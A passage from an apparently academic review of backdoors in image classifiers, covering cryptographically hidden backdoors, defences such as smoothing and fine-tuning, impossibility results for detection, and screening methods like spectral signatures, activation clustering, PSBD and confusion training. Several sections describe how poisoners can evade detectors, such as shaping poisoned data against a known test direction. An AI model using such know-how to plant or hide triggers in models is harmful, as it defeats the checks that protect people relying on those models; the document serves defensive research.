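Six statistical comparisons found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models. Three examined the random directions to see whether they looked normally distributed and whether any combination of them varied too much, and three compared the models' behaviour. Two of the tests gave the same result at ten settings with different sizes of input, key and hidden layer. Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models to check that the behavioural tests were sensitive enough, and again found no difference. This doesn't show that the tests are sensitive, because a sound test should find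 no difference between two clean models. A better check would have been to run them on a crudely backdoored model that they ought to catch.

In the experiment, the mechanism worked and some standard tests missed it. This doesn't show that the model is undetectable, because the inputs had at most 128 numbers, and the researchers chose these sizes for convenience without linking them to any known level of security. They also didn't try tests designed to find this backdoor or examine whether it survives further training.

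### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor is harmless if the defender can stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to do this during training, after training, and when the model classifies an image.

During training, the customer can require a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers, or generate them jointly with the supplier, since the random-features backdoor is hidden in those numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. It also suits only a customer who knows exactly which algorithm to run and needs only computing power, because a customer who relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed algorithm to check.

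After training, the customer can fine-tune the model on clean images. Against the attack on pre-trained classifiers, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoor in ResNet-18 on house numbers but had almost no effect in ConvNet and ViT on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy often recovered within one round even where the backdoor survived, so a customer who checked only clean accuracy could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

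In principle, an adversary can prevent fine-tuning from removing a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent can't change, because the gradient is zero for every weight. But a customer who tried to adapt such a network would notice that training had no effect. It is an open question whether the white-box backdoors for random features can also survive further training.

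When the model classifies an image, the customer can use smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of the image. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, the copies of a triggered image look much like those of the original, and the two averages are nearly equal. This holds for any model, even a maliciously designed one. Suppose the model's output runs from −1 to 1 and the customer adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. A trigger with an L2 norm of 0.1σ can then change the average by at most 0.08, but one with a norm of 2σ could change it by up to 1.37, which may be enough to reverse the answer.

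Smoothing therefore requires the trigger to be below a certain size. An opaque four-by-four patch can have a norm of 3.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and noise much larger than that would destroy the image. The triggers in the experiments on pre-trained classifiers could change each colour value by up to 24/255, which allows a norm of up to 5.2 on a 32-by-32 image. At tolerable noise levels, smoothing can guarantee protection only against much fainter triggers. An adversary who knows how much noise the customer will add can also design the backdoor to withstand it.

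Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should put more effort into removing backdoors with methods that don't depend on detection. They cite a theoretical study of this approach, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025). A defender who adopts it accepts extra computation and lower accuracy even for clean models.

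## The view that assumptions about triggers matter more than access

The first two views disagree about whether full access makes a backdoor more or less anomalous. On the third view, that question has no general answer, because a pattern is anomalous only in relation to what natural images contain. Suppose most of the animals with red collars in a training set are dogs, and the classifier learns to label any animal with a red collar "dog". The collar is a trigger if an adversary added those pictures, but a quirk of the data if the photographers happened to meet more dogs with red collars. The training set and the trained model could be identical in both cases, so no test of either could show which had happened.

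Anyone inspecting a classifier for a backdoor has to assume something about natural images (for example, that red collars are as common on cats as on dogs) or about triggers (for example, that adversaries use small patches that don't occur in nature). A detector works when its assumptions hold, and the adversary's access matters only if it helps the adversary violate them.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

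Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to illustrate the problem. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on an image from another class. Hats already occur in ImageNet, though rarely, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. An adversary may not need to alter the training data at all. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of a fish can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers make classifiers more likely to label CIFAR-10 images "deer".

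Khaddaj and colleagues then identified the assumptions behind existing defences:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Triggered and clean images form separate groups in the network's internal representation | The adversary designs the attack to make the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch | The adversary uses something else that people won't notice, such as a hat |
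| Poisoned images don't help the model to classify clean ones | The poisoned images keep their correct labels |
| The features needed for good accuracy occur in more images than the adversary can alter | Useful features are rare, as many are in real datasets |

The last assumption lets a defender guarantee that no attack below a certain size will succeed. On real data, however, the guarantee covers only very small attacks unless the defender accepts a large loss of accuracy.

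### The backdoor as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains cat ears or a red square. To define its strength, they consider many models trained on random subsets of the data. They look at how each model treats images that have the feature but were not in its subset. The margin is the model's score for the image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin when the subset contains exactly k images with the feature. The feature's strength is

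s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the benefit of one more example. If the average margin is 2.00 with 100 red-square images and 2.03 with 101, then s(100) = 0.03. One more picture containing sky would change almost nothing, because the model has already seen thousands.

If p images are poisoned and each subset contains a fraction a of the training set, a typical subset contains about ap poisoned images. The formal assumption is that, at k = ap, the trigger is stronger by at least some margin δ than every other feature that occurs in p images.

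The argument for this assumption relies on the attack succeeding. A model trained without poisoned images does badly on them, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g(p) is high, so the strength must be large somewhere between 0 and p. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one. However, the strength may not be large at ap, where the method measures it.

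The defender doesn't know which feature to measure. For each experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. From the results they estimated how much each training image helps the model classify every other image. This effect is strong among poisoned images, so the defender looks for a group of images in which it is unusually strong. The researchers prove that the poisoned images are the group with the strongest effect if δ is large enough compared with the error in the estimates.

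Finding the best group exactly would take too much computation, so the algorithm starts from a random group and keeps making the swap that most improves it. It runs this search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. Images that often end up in the final groups get high scores, and the defender removes the highest-scoring 10% and retrains the classifier.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
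|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 750 | 87.9% | 0.8% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 2,500 | 96.4% | 1.4% | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 750 | 50.5% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 2,500 | 99.2% | 2.3% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Clean-label, perturbed images | about 75 | 15.7% | 0.9% | 86.9% | 83.8% |
| Clean-label, perturbed images | about 250 | 58.6% | 0.8% | 87.1% | 84.9% |
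| Clean-label, unperturbed images | about 250 | 26.1% | 3.6% | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Clean-label, unperturbed images | about 500 | 50.6% | 3.4% | 86.9% | 84.8% |

The counts for the clean-label attacks are estimates. The paper gives rates of 1.5% to 10% of the training set, but its plots fit those rates only if the rates are percentages of the target class.

The algorithm disabled all eight backdoors. A rival method, which assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better on the first six attacks but left attack success rates of 9.9% and 26.1% on the last two. Those are clean-label attacks, where one would expect its assumption to fail.

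The second attack in the table initially violated the strongest-feature assumption. Subsets of half the training set already contained about 1,235 poisoned images, so adding one more made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers solved this by using subsets of 30% instead. They could see the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes and train 100,000 models for each.

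The method also discards many clean images. Removing 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set removes 5,000 images, and if the attacker poisoned 750, at least 4,250 of those removed are clean. Some feature is always the strongest, so the defender would remove just as many images from a dataset with no poisoned images. The method can therefore clean a dataset that contains a backdoor, but it can't establish whether a dataset contains one. It also requires access to the training set.

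### Backdoor detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a more general limit. In their model, clean training examples follow a distribution P₀. The adversary replaces a share γ of them with examples from another distribution, P_b, so the poisoned training set follows

P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀.

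The training set of N examples is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, and an ordinary algorithm trains a model on it. The detector has to guess whether the training set was poisoned. Its risk is the probability that it guesses wrongly, so a risk of 1/2 is no better than chance. A detector has error α if its risk is at most α for every pair (P₀, P_b) on an agreed list of possibilities. The choice of list expresses all assumptions about natural images and triggers.

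Pichler and colleagues compare four detectors, each with at least as much information as the one before:

| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model and some extra clean examples |
| Type 1 | The training set and some extra clean examples |
| Type 2 | The training set and the exact distribution P₀ |
| Type 3 | The training set, P₀ and P_b |

The impossibility theorem puts almost no restriction on the list, which includes every pair of clean and poisoned distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no Type 2 detector can guarantee a risk below 1/2, even when β is small and the two distributions hardly overlap, which should make detection easier. The same limit applies to Type 0 and Type 1 detectors because they have less information.

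An example with invented numbers illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose there are a million possible images, all equally common in clean data. The adversary secretly picks 10,000 of them and fills the whole training set from that selection. The distance between the clean and poisoned distributions is then 0.99. A detector given the selection could judge whether the training set was poisoned from a single image, with an error rate of only 0.5%.

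A detector that doesn't know the selection can only look for repeated images. With 20 training images, the chance of a repeat is about 2%, and without one the set looks exactly like a random draw from the full million. The proof shows that, for at least one possible selection, a detector's risk is at least 48%. With 1,000 training images, the poisoned set would contain about 50 matching pairs, while a clean set would usually contain at most one, so counting repeats would reveal the poisoning. But with enough possible images, even a very large training set would contain no repeats.

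When the number of possible examples |X| is finite, a Type 2 detector can have error α only if

N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √[(ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/2α)].

The number of training examples the detector needs grows roughly with the square root of |X|, the number of possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so |X| is 256^3072. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the detector would need at least 10^3697 training images, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The figure is 10^116 for black-and-white handwritten digits and only about 60 for Iris, a small table of flower measurements.

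Real backdoors in CIFAR-10 models may still be detectable despite these figures. The calculation treats every arrangement of pixels as a possible natural image, although nearly all of them look like noise. An inspector who knows something about photographs can use a much shorter list, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The full list also includes poisoned distributions that wouldn't give the model a working backdoor. In the example with a million images, the secret selection has no connection with any trigger or target class. A detector that had to catch only effective attacks would have an easier task. The theorem shows that a detector needs assumptions, but it doesn't show how strong they have to be.

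Pichler and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is possible. If there are few possible examples, a detector can count how often each one occurs and compare the counts with P₀. This is certain to give error α if

α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²).

With 100 possible images, 10% poisoning and the same α and β as before, about 3.8 million training examples are enough. That is a lot of data for a set of images small enough to represent with seven black-and-white pixels.

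Detection is also possible if the list is suitably restricted. If and only if outliers are learnable, a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows the attack. Outliers are learnable when some procedure can learn, from clean examples alone, to recognise data from any other source on the list. The result doesn't extend to Type 0, so it offers no assurance to an inspector who has only the finished model.

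### A detector that the adversary has studied

Pichler and colleagues built a small example to show how an adversary who knows the detector can exploit it. Points labelled +1 cluster around (1, 1), and points labelled −1 cluster around (−1, −1). The detector multiplies each point by its label, projects the result onto the direction (0.981, 0.196), and checks whether the projected values follow the bell curve expected of clean data.

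The adversary, who knows this direction, shifts a typical +1 point from (1, 1) to about (−1.70, 2.50) and changes its label to −1, and does the reverse to points from the other class. The altered points keep the same average along the detector's direction, about 1.18. In a set of 150 points, roughly half of them altered, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm, although the poisoning had moved the classifier's decision boundary.

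A second measurement at right angles to the first would have easily exposed this attack. Clean points average about 0.8 in that direction and altered ones about −2.8, a gap far larger than the natural spread of 0.5. Because the second measurement separates the points so clearly, the example shows only the danger of relying on one published test.

### Trigger-like weaknesses in clean models

An effective trigger doesn't prove tampering, because clean models commonly have trigger-like weaknesses too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for equivalents of 20 known attacks and found 315. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them. A scanner meant to find only tampering should have flagged none, whereas one meant to find anything an adversary could exploit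 missed at least 250.

Reese and colleagues studied the same problem in the TrojAI programme. They took each research team's best detector and counted the clean models that no more than half of these detectors judged correctly. In the five image-classification rounds they examined, there were 27 such models among 518 clean ones, ranging from 1 of 108 in one round to 7 of 50 in another. Combining detectors by majority vote would not prevent most of these false alarms, because the detectors tend to make them on the same models.

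Some of these errors may come from unusual training rather than from a trigger-like weakness. In one image round, the six misjudged models tended to have had especially strong adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool the model. No other setting differed significantly. Six models is a small sample, but the same tendency appeared in a later round with text models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector for language models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above its alarm threshold. A detector's baseline for normal models therefore includes assumptions about how honest people train them.

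Reese and colleagues tested traffic-sign models from TrojAI's Round 11 directly for trigger-like patches. For each model, they optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in a corner of the background, to produce a consistent wrong answer. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it and resembled the polygons that TrojAI had used as triggers.

On average, the patches worked slightly better on clean models than on backdoored ones. Unlike the clean models, some backdoored models had very effective small patches, many of which were rediscovered triggers. Among small patches with a success rate above 80%, 73% of those applied to a class with a planted trigger led to that trigger's target class. Of those applied to classes without a planted trigger, 18% led to some planted trigger's target class. When the researchers removed the patches that shared a source or target class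 with a planted trigger, the results for clean and backdoored models were similar.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are less severe than planted triggers. The planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time, while other small patches on the sign worked less than 80% of the time. (Their concluding sentence applies the 80% limit to patches that share a class with a planted trigger, but this contradicts their analysis and is probably a slip.) They also conclude that natural weaknesses didn't distort the programme's scores. The evidence for this is thin, because Round 11 had only one clean model that most detectors misjudged. A round with more false alarms would have been a better test.

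The same team looked for exploitable shortcuts in a satellite-image classifier with an accuracy of 67%. For each type of facility, they compared error rates under different conditions, such as time of day or location. The error rate for military facilities photographed between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at other times, with a z-score of −14.3. The z-score measures how unlikely a difference is to be due to chance, not how large it is, and it grows with the number of images. The researchers reported the most extreme result from many possible time windows. A change in the error rate is also a weaker effect than a trigger that leads to a chosen class. The team left open whether models with such weaknesses cause more false alarms.

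### Substitute triggers

Planted backdoors raise the opposite difficulty, because an inspector may find a working trigger that the adversary never used. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tested whether someone can control a poisoned classifier if they have the model but not the secret trigger or the training data. Their method alters images so that the model's sensitivities show up as patches of colour, and a person then chooses which patches to try as triggers.

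They tested it on ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes and three kinds of poisoning: BadNets, hidden-trigger poisoning (HTBA) and a clean-label attack (CLBD).

| Attack | Original trigger, two classes | Substitute, two classes | Original trigger, five classes | Substitute, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.6% | 98.8% | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| HTBA | 94.0% | 99.8% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
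| CLBD | 90.0% | 93.8% | 59.0% | 67.9% |

The substitute trigger worked better than the original in every case, and often looked quite different from it. Random pieces of the same altered images succeeded only 8% to 20% of the time. The original triggers in the five-class models were rather weak, which made them easier to improve on, and the test sets contained only 50 or 200 images. But the method also worked on TrojAI models whose original triggers Sun and colleagues didn't know. The average success rate fell from 98.8% in the simplest round to 82.2% in the hardest of the four they tried.

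They then asked 15 people with a basic knowledge of machine learning to judge whether 50 TrojAI models were poisoned. The five who used the new method were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for a group using ordinary adversarial images and 52% for one using maps of the pixels that most influenced the model. The first group's triggers worked 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% of the time on clean ones.

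That gap is evidence against the strongest form of the third view. These participants could often recognise a poisoned model without knowing its trigger or having a theory of natural images. But they did have some assumptions, since they were looking for distinctive patches of colour, and Sun and colleagues excluded filters, warps and blended patterns. A black-and-white trigger left no clear patch of colour to notice, although the researchers still found substitute triggers that worked better than the original.

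Reese and colleagues found no comparable gap between clean and backdoored models once they set aside rediscovered triggers. The two studies used different models and patch sizes, but their search methods may also explain the difference. Sun and colleagues' participants cut patches from a few altered images, while Reese and colleagues optimised patches directly against the model. A more intensive search finds more weaknesses in clean models, which raises the risk of false alarms.

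Sun and colleagues conclude that a poisoned classifier can't have a secret backdoor. That conclusion is too general, since Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor can't be triggered without the secret key, but it may hold for backdoors learned from poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that these backdoors lack this protection, at least when an efficient algorithm can learn to recognise the trigger.

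### Telling malice from accident

An effective pattern is weak evidence about anyone's intentions, because it may be a natural weakness, the adversary's trigger, or a substitute that the adversary doesn't know about. A pattern that looks accidental doesn't clear the supplier, since substitutes can look nothing like the original trigger. Records of where the data came from and who trained the model may be better evidence of intent than the pattern itself.

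A customer deciding whether to use a classifier in a car should worry about a sticker that makes it read stop signs as speed limits, whether or not anyone intended the weakness. For such decisions, one could define a backdoor as a patch that makes the classifier give the same answer whatever the rest of the image contains. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network has such a patch is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder in the worst case than NP-complete problems. Many real networks may still be quick to check. But the definition requires the patch to work on every possible input, including noise, so it would miss a trigger that works on 99% of photographs.

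Intent matters more when a customer is deciding whether to trust a supplier or report a crime. False alarms are then harmful, and estimating their rate requires a realistic sample of clean models. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models and don't report how often the defences would flag clean ones.

### Whether detectors need to catch every trigger

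People who build detectors can reply that they only need to catch the triggers that adversaries actually use. A sticker has to work at different distances and in different lighting, and a faint pattern has to survive image compression. These requirements rule out most of the strange distributions in the impossibility theorem. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases. The certified detector CBD guarantees detection of small, robust triggers, and *RPP* (2026) offers a comparable guarantee for individual triggered images, under conditions on how the model responds to noise. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because both assume a narrower set of possible attacks.

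The reply is a good answer to the claim that detection is hopeless. It is less convincing against an adversary who knows the detector, because triggers can change once defenders publish their methods. K-arm's perfect record on patches, for instance, didn't carry over to photo filters. The TrojAI teams had tuned their detectors to the polygon patches that the programme used, so their results on those patches are little evidence of how well the detectors would find unfamiliar triggers. Pichler and colleagues recommend letting the adversary choose its attack after seeing the detector, but few tests allow this.

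Access still matters because some of the assumptions are about training rather than triggers. FeatureRE's designers weakened their own detector by changing the training loss, which a black-box poisoner can't do. This poisoner can still choose a hat instead of a sticker as the trigger, which may defeat a detector that looks for small patches. But the poisoner has to rely on the victim's training to hide any traces the hat leaves in the network.

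## What poisoned training data reveal that a delivered model does not

The argument that an adversary with full access can hide a backdoor at least as well as a poisoner holds only if the defender has the same material in both cases. But a company that trained its own classifier can retrain on the poisoned images as often as it likes, with any network and training procedure, while one that downloaded a classifier usually has only the weights. Even if the uploader names a training set, that set may be clean, because an adversary who edited the weights did not need to poison it.

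The first two views therefore disagree partly because one considers only how well each adversary can hide a backdoor inside a network, while the other considers how likely the defender is to notice it using everything available to examine. The second comparison favours a defender who faces a poisoner, since a defender with the training set can always ignore it and inspect the model alone. This advantage disappears if the company publishes its poisoned model without the data.

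### Spectral signatures

Most dataset screening starts by training a network on the suspect data and then looks for images that the network handles differently from others with the same label. The spectral signatures method, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, treats each label separately:

1. Record the features R(x) of every image x with that label, usually from the layer before the last.
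2. Compute the average of these features, R̄, and subtract it from each image's features.
3. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which the results vary most.
4. Give each image the score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², the square of its distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain. The usual number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects.

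Suppose 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images share a label, and the defender removes the 750 with the highest scores. In the feature space, the centres of the two groups are 6 units apart, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The poisoned images make up one-eleventh of the total, so the overall average lies one-eleventh of the way from the clean centre to the poisoned one. Measured from that average along v, the clean images centre on −0.55 and the poisoned ones on 5.45. The average score is about 1.3 for clean images and 31 for poisoned ones. The 750 highest scores should include practically all the poisoned images and about 250 clean ones, or 5% of the clean images with that label.

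This works only if the poisoned images determine the direction v. If p is their share of the images with that label and D is the distance between the two centres, the poisoning adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the centres. In the example it adds about 3, for a total of about 4. But if the clean images had a variance of 9 in another direction, perhaps because some show a blue sky and others a forest, v would follow that direction. The poisoned images would then score much like the rest, so removing 750 of the 5,500 images would catch only about 68 of the poisoned ones and leave about 432.

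The formula also implies that the method can fail if there are too few or too many poisoned images. At the same distance, 25 poisoned images add only 0.18 to the variance. With 5,000, the average lies halfway between the two groups, and both get equally high scores.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, another method from 2018, divides the images with each label into two groups. It reduces each image's features to about ten numbers by principal component analysis, then groups the images by k-means. K-means places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

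Because k-means returns two groups even when the data form only one, the defender has to check whether the division is real. For one image, let a be its average distance from the other images in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

An image with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75, which indicates a clear division, while one with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2. If the average score for a label exceeds a threshold, the method reports a backdoor and removes the smaller group, so it would remove the wrong group if most images with that label were poisoned.

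### The same poisoned data in two networks

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, compared these methods on 18 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Each had 500 to 600 poisoned images under one label, with a trigger that was either very faint or only a few pixels. The researchers trained two networks on each version, a wide one with up to 512 filters per layer and a compact one with up to 64. Clean accuracy was about 92% for the wide networks and 91% for the compact ones, and every attack succeeded at least 86% of the time on both.

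The researchers also tested a screening method based on their own form of trigger inversion, which searches for a small added pattern. For screening, subtracting the pattern must also change the network's labels for as many images as possible in the suspected target class. Subtracting the trigger from a poisoned picture of a dog labelled "airplane" approximately restores the original picture, and the network classifies it as a dog. Subtracting it from a picture of a real airplane changes little. The defender removes the images whose labels change. A customer who has only the weights might recover the same pattern but would have no poisoned images to subtract it from.

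The following averages over the 18 attacks are calculated from the researchers' results. The percentages of clean images refer only to those with the target label.

| Method | Poisoned images found, wide network | Clean images removed, wide network | Poisoned images found, compact network | Clean images removed, compact network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 89.3% | 10.4% | 47.2% | 15.0% |
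| Activation clustering | 91.5% | 5.3% | 71.8% | 31.3% |
| Subtracting the trigger | 95.6% | 4.0% | 95.6% | 7.6% |

For the two older methods, the choice of network mattered a great deal, even with the same poisoned data. The defender makes that choice, and a black-box poisoner can neither control nor predict it. The defender can't be sure which network will work best, but can try several.

Xiang and colleagues gave the older methods an advantage in the comparison. They gave both the poisoned label, and set spectral signatures to remove 1,000 images, roughly twice the number of poisoned ones. Without the label, activation clustering failed to flag the right one in at least 11 of the 18 attacks on the wide network. The new method identified the right label in all 36 cases and raised one false alarm on 12 clean models. After the defender removed the suspicious images and retrained, no attack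 succeeded more than 4.9% of the time. But the method assumes that the trigger is a fixed, faint pattern added to the image. It would probably have difficulty with a warp, which subtraction can't undo.

### Watching how predictions shift

A newer method, Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection (PSBD), tests whether the network's predicted label for each image changes when a random share of its neurons is switched off. Trainers normally use this technique, called dropout, during training, but the defender applies it to a trained network. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, found that at a suitable dropout rate, the predicted label changed for about 80% of clean images but almost no triggered images. On CIFAR-10, most of the clean images whose label changed were reclassified into the target class.

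The researchers argue that dropout removes much of the detail that distinguishes a truck from a ship, so the network predicts whichever class its remaining neurons are biased toward, but that the connection between the trigger and the target class is strong enough to survive. As evidence, they show that a clean image and its triggered version produce very different features without dropout and nearly identical ones with it.

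For each image, let c be the class that the network predicts without dropout and P_c(x) its confidence in that class. The defender runs the network k times with dropout (three times in the researchers' pilot tests) and computes

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − average confidence in c with dropout.

Prediction shift uncertainty (PSU) is the average drop in the network's confidence in its original label when dropout is applied. Suppose the network is 95% confident that a clean image shows a ship, but its confidence falls to 20%, 10% and 15% in three runs with dropout. The PSU is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. If its confidence in a triggered image's label falls only from 99% to an average of 98%, the PSU is 0.01. The method flags training images whose PSU is below the 25th percentile for a small set of clean images, which don't need labels. The defender looks for a dropout rate at which close to 80% of these clean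 images change label but a noticeably smaller share of the whole training set does.

Li and colleagues tested PSBD on seven attacks. The table gives the share of poisoned images PSBD found, followed in brackets by the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% (10.4%) | 98.7% (20.2%) | 98.9% (8.8%) |
| WaNet | 100.0% (11.6%) | 99.6% (11.5%) | 95.9% (8.6%) |
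| LC (clean-label) | 99.2% (13.0%) | 94.4% (20.3%) | 83.9% (3.9%) |
| Adap-blend | 98.2% (18.4%) | 89.9% (19.4%) | 94.9% (9.5%) |
| Mean of all seven | 99.4% (13.6%) | 95.5% (19.2%) | 92.9% (12.1%) |

The poisoning rate was 1% or 2% for Adap-blend and 10% for the others. At the average rates, PSBD would remove all but about 30 of the 5,000 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 training set, along with about 6,100 clean ones. The threshold also makes PSBD a poor test of whether a dataset is poisoned. Images in a clean dataset should score much like the clean comparison set, so the method should flag about a quarter of them.

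Spectral signatures did no better than chance in the same test. On CIFAR-10, the method flagged an average of 44% of the poisoned images and 46% of the clean ones. The high poisoning rate probably explains much of the difference from the results of Xiang and colleagues. At a rate of 10%, the target label in CIFAR-10 has about as many poisoned images as clean ones, and the two groups get similar scores when they are about equal in size.

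### Confusion training

A defender who controls training can also train a network deliberately badly. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues proposed this method, confusion training, in 2023. The defender trains on the suspect data together with a small set of trusted clean images whose labels the defender has replaced with random ones. In simplified form, training minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the suspect data + λ Σ ℓ(f(x), random label) over the trusted images,

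where ℓ is the usual loss and λ sets how much weight the random labels get.

The two parts of the loss conflict on ordinary images. The network learns from the suspect data that wheels and a cargo bed mean "truck", while the trusted images show trucks with labels such as "frog" and "ship". With enough weight on the random labels, the network can't learn to recognise trucks reliably. But no trusted image carries the trigger, so the network still learns to associate the trigger with the target class. Afterwards, the defender looks for training images whose given labels the network still predicts, because these are likely to be poisoned. The defender can repeat the process, concentrating on the most suspicious images.

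A customer who downloads a model from a dishonest supplier can also train it on random labels, but has no poisoned images to sort. Confusion training also depends on whether the network can learn the trigger separately from ordinary features. Triggers that resemble the target class, such as those of AdvDoor and Narcissus, might be harder to isolate because the random labels would disrupt the features they rely on.

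### What a poisoner needs to succeed

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) worked out how the trigger and poisoning rate affect an attack's success. Their main theorem covers two-class classifiers and triggers that add the same vector η to every image, or to the features a network extracts from it.

Let ρ be the poisoning rate and ‖η‖ the trigger's length in the L2 norm. Let e be the model's expected error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Let h(r) be the probability that a clean image lies at least r from the centre of its class, measured along the trigger's direction. If the two classes give different values, h is the larger one. In its simplest case, the theorem says that

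error on clean images ≤ (e + C·h(‖η‖/4)) / (1 − ρ),

error on triggered images ≤ (e + C·h(‖η‖/4)) / ρ,

where C is a constant that depends on how one measures error. Error on triggered images means failing to give the target label. A trigger that points partly along the line between the two class centres must also be long enough for the theorem to apply.

The bounds contain three influences on success:

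- **Poisoning rate.** At a rate of 1%, the second bound divides by 0.01 and the first by 0.99. Light poisoning therefore barely affects clean accuracy, but gives the adversary a much weaker assurance that the trigger will work.
- **Magnitude.** A longer trigger moves images further from the clean ones, so h falls. If clean images have a standard deviation of 1 along the trigger's direction and follow a normal distribution, a trigger of length 8 gives h(2), or about 4.6%.
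- **Direction.** If the standard deviation in that direction is only 0.5, the same trigger gives a value of about 0.006%. The best direction is the one in which clean images vary least.

For normally distributed data, the researchers also found that the squared length of the trigger, ‖η‖², has to grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of training examples, if the trigger points in the best direction and the poisoning rate is fixed. Going from a thousand to a million examples doubles ln n, so the required length rises by a factor of about 1.4. If clean images don't vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction can succeed. A simple example is the dark corner of handwritten digit images, where Gu and colleagues placed a single bright pixel.

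The theorem is about an attack's success and doesn't predict how often a defender will detect it. But it helps explain why screening is possible, because a successful trigger has to separate triggered images from clean ones relative to the clean images' natural spread. In a direction with little natural spread, this separation can be small in absolute terms. Spectral signatures uses the direction of greatest variance, so it could miss the separation unless the network enlarges it in its features.

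Wang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, 20% of it poisoned. The most effective trigger direction was at right angles to the line between the class centres and was also the direction in which the data varied least. On CIFAR-10, raising the pixel value of a patch from 15 to 30, on a scale of 255, increased its success rate from 87% to 99%. Relative to the data's natural spread, WaNet, Adap-blend and a related patch attack also changed images more in low-variance dimensions than BadNets did.

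### The trade-off between staying hidden and surviving repair

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that researchers underestimate defences when they study detection and removal separately. Poisoning more images makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

They measured detection on the finished models, without using the training data. Their detector uses a form of trigger inversion. It first repairs a copy of the model, then searches for a pattern that makes the original produce the target label while the repaired copy still classifies images correctly. Patterns that exploit natural weaknesses should affect both models, so comparing the two should reduce false alarms from those weaknesses. The researchers varied the number of poisoned images and trained 20 models at each setting on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The trigger was a picture of an apple that covered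 less than 1% of the image.

| Dataset and type of attack | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | AUC of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dirty-label | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, dirty-label | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, dirty-label | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, dirty-label | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

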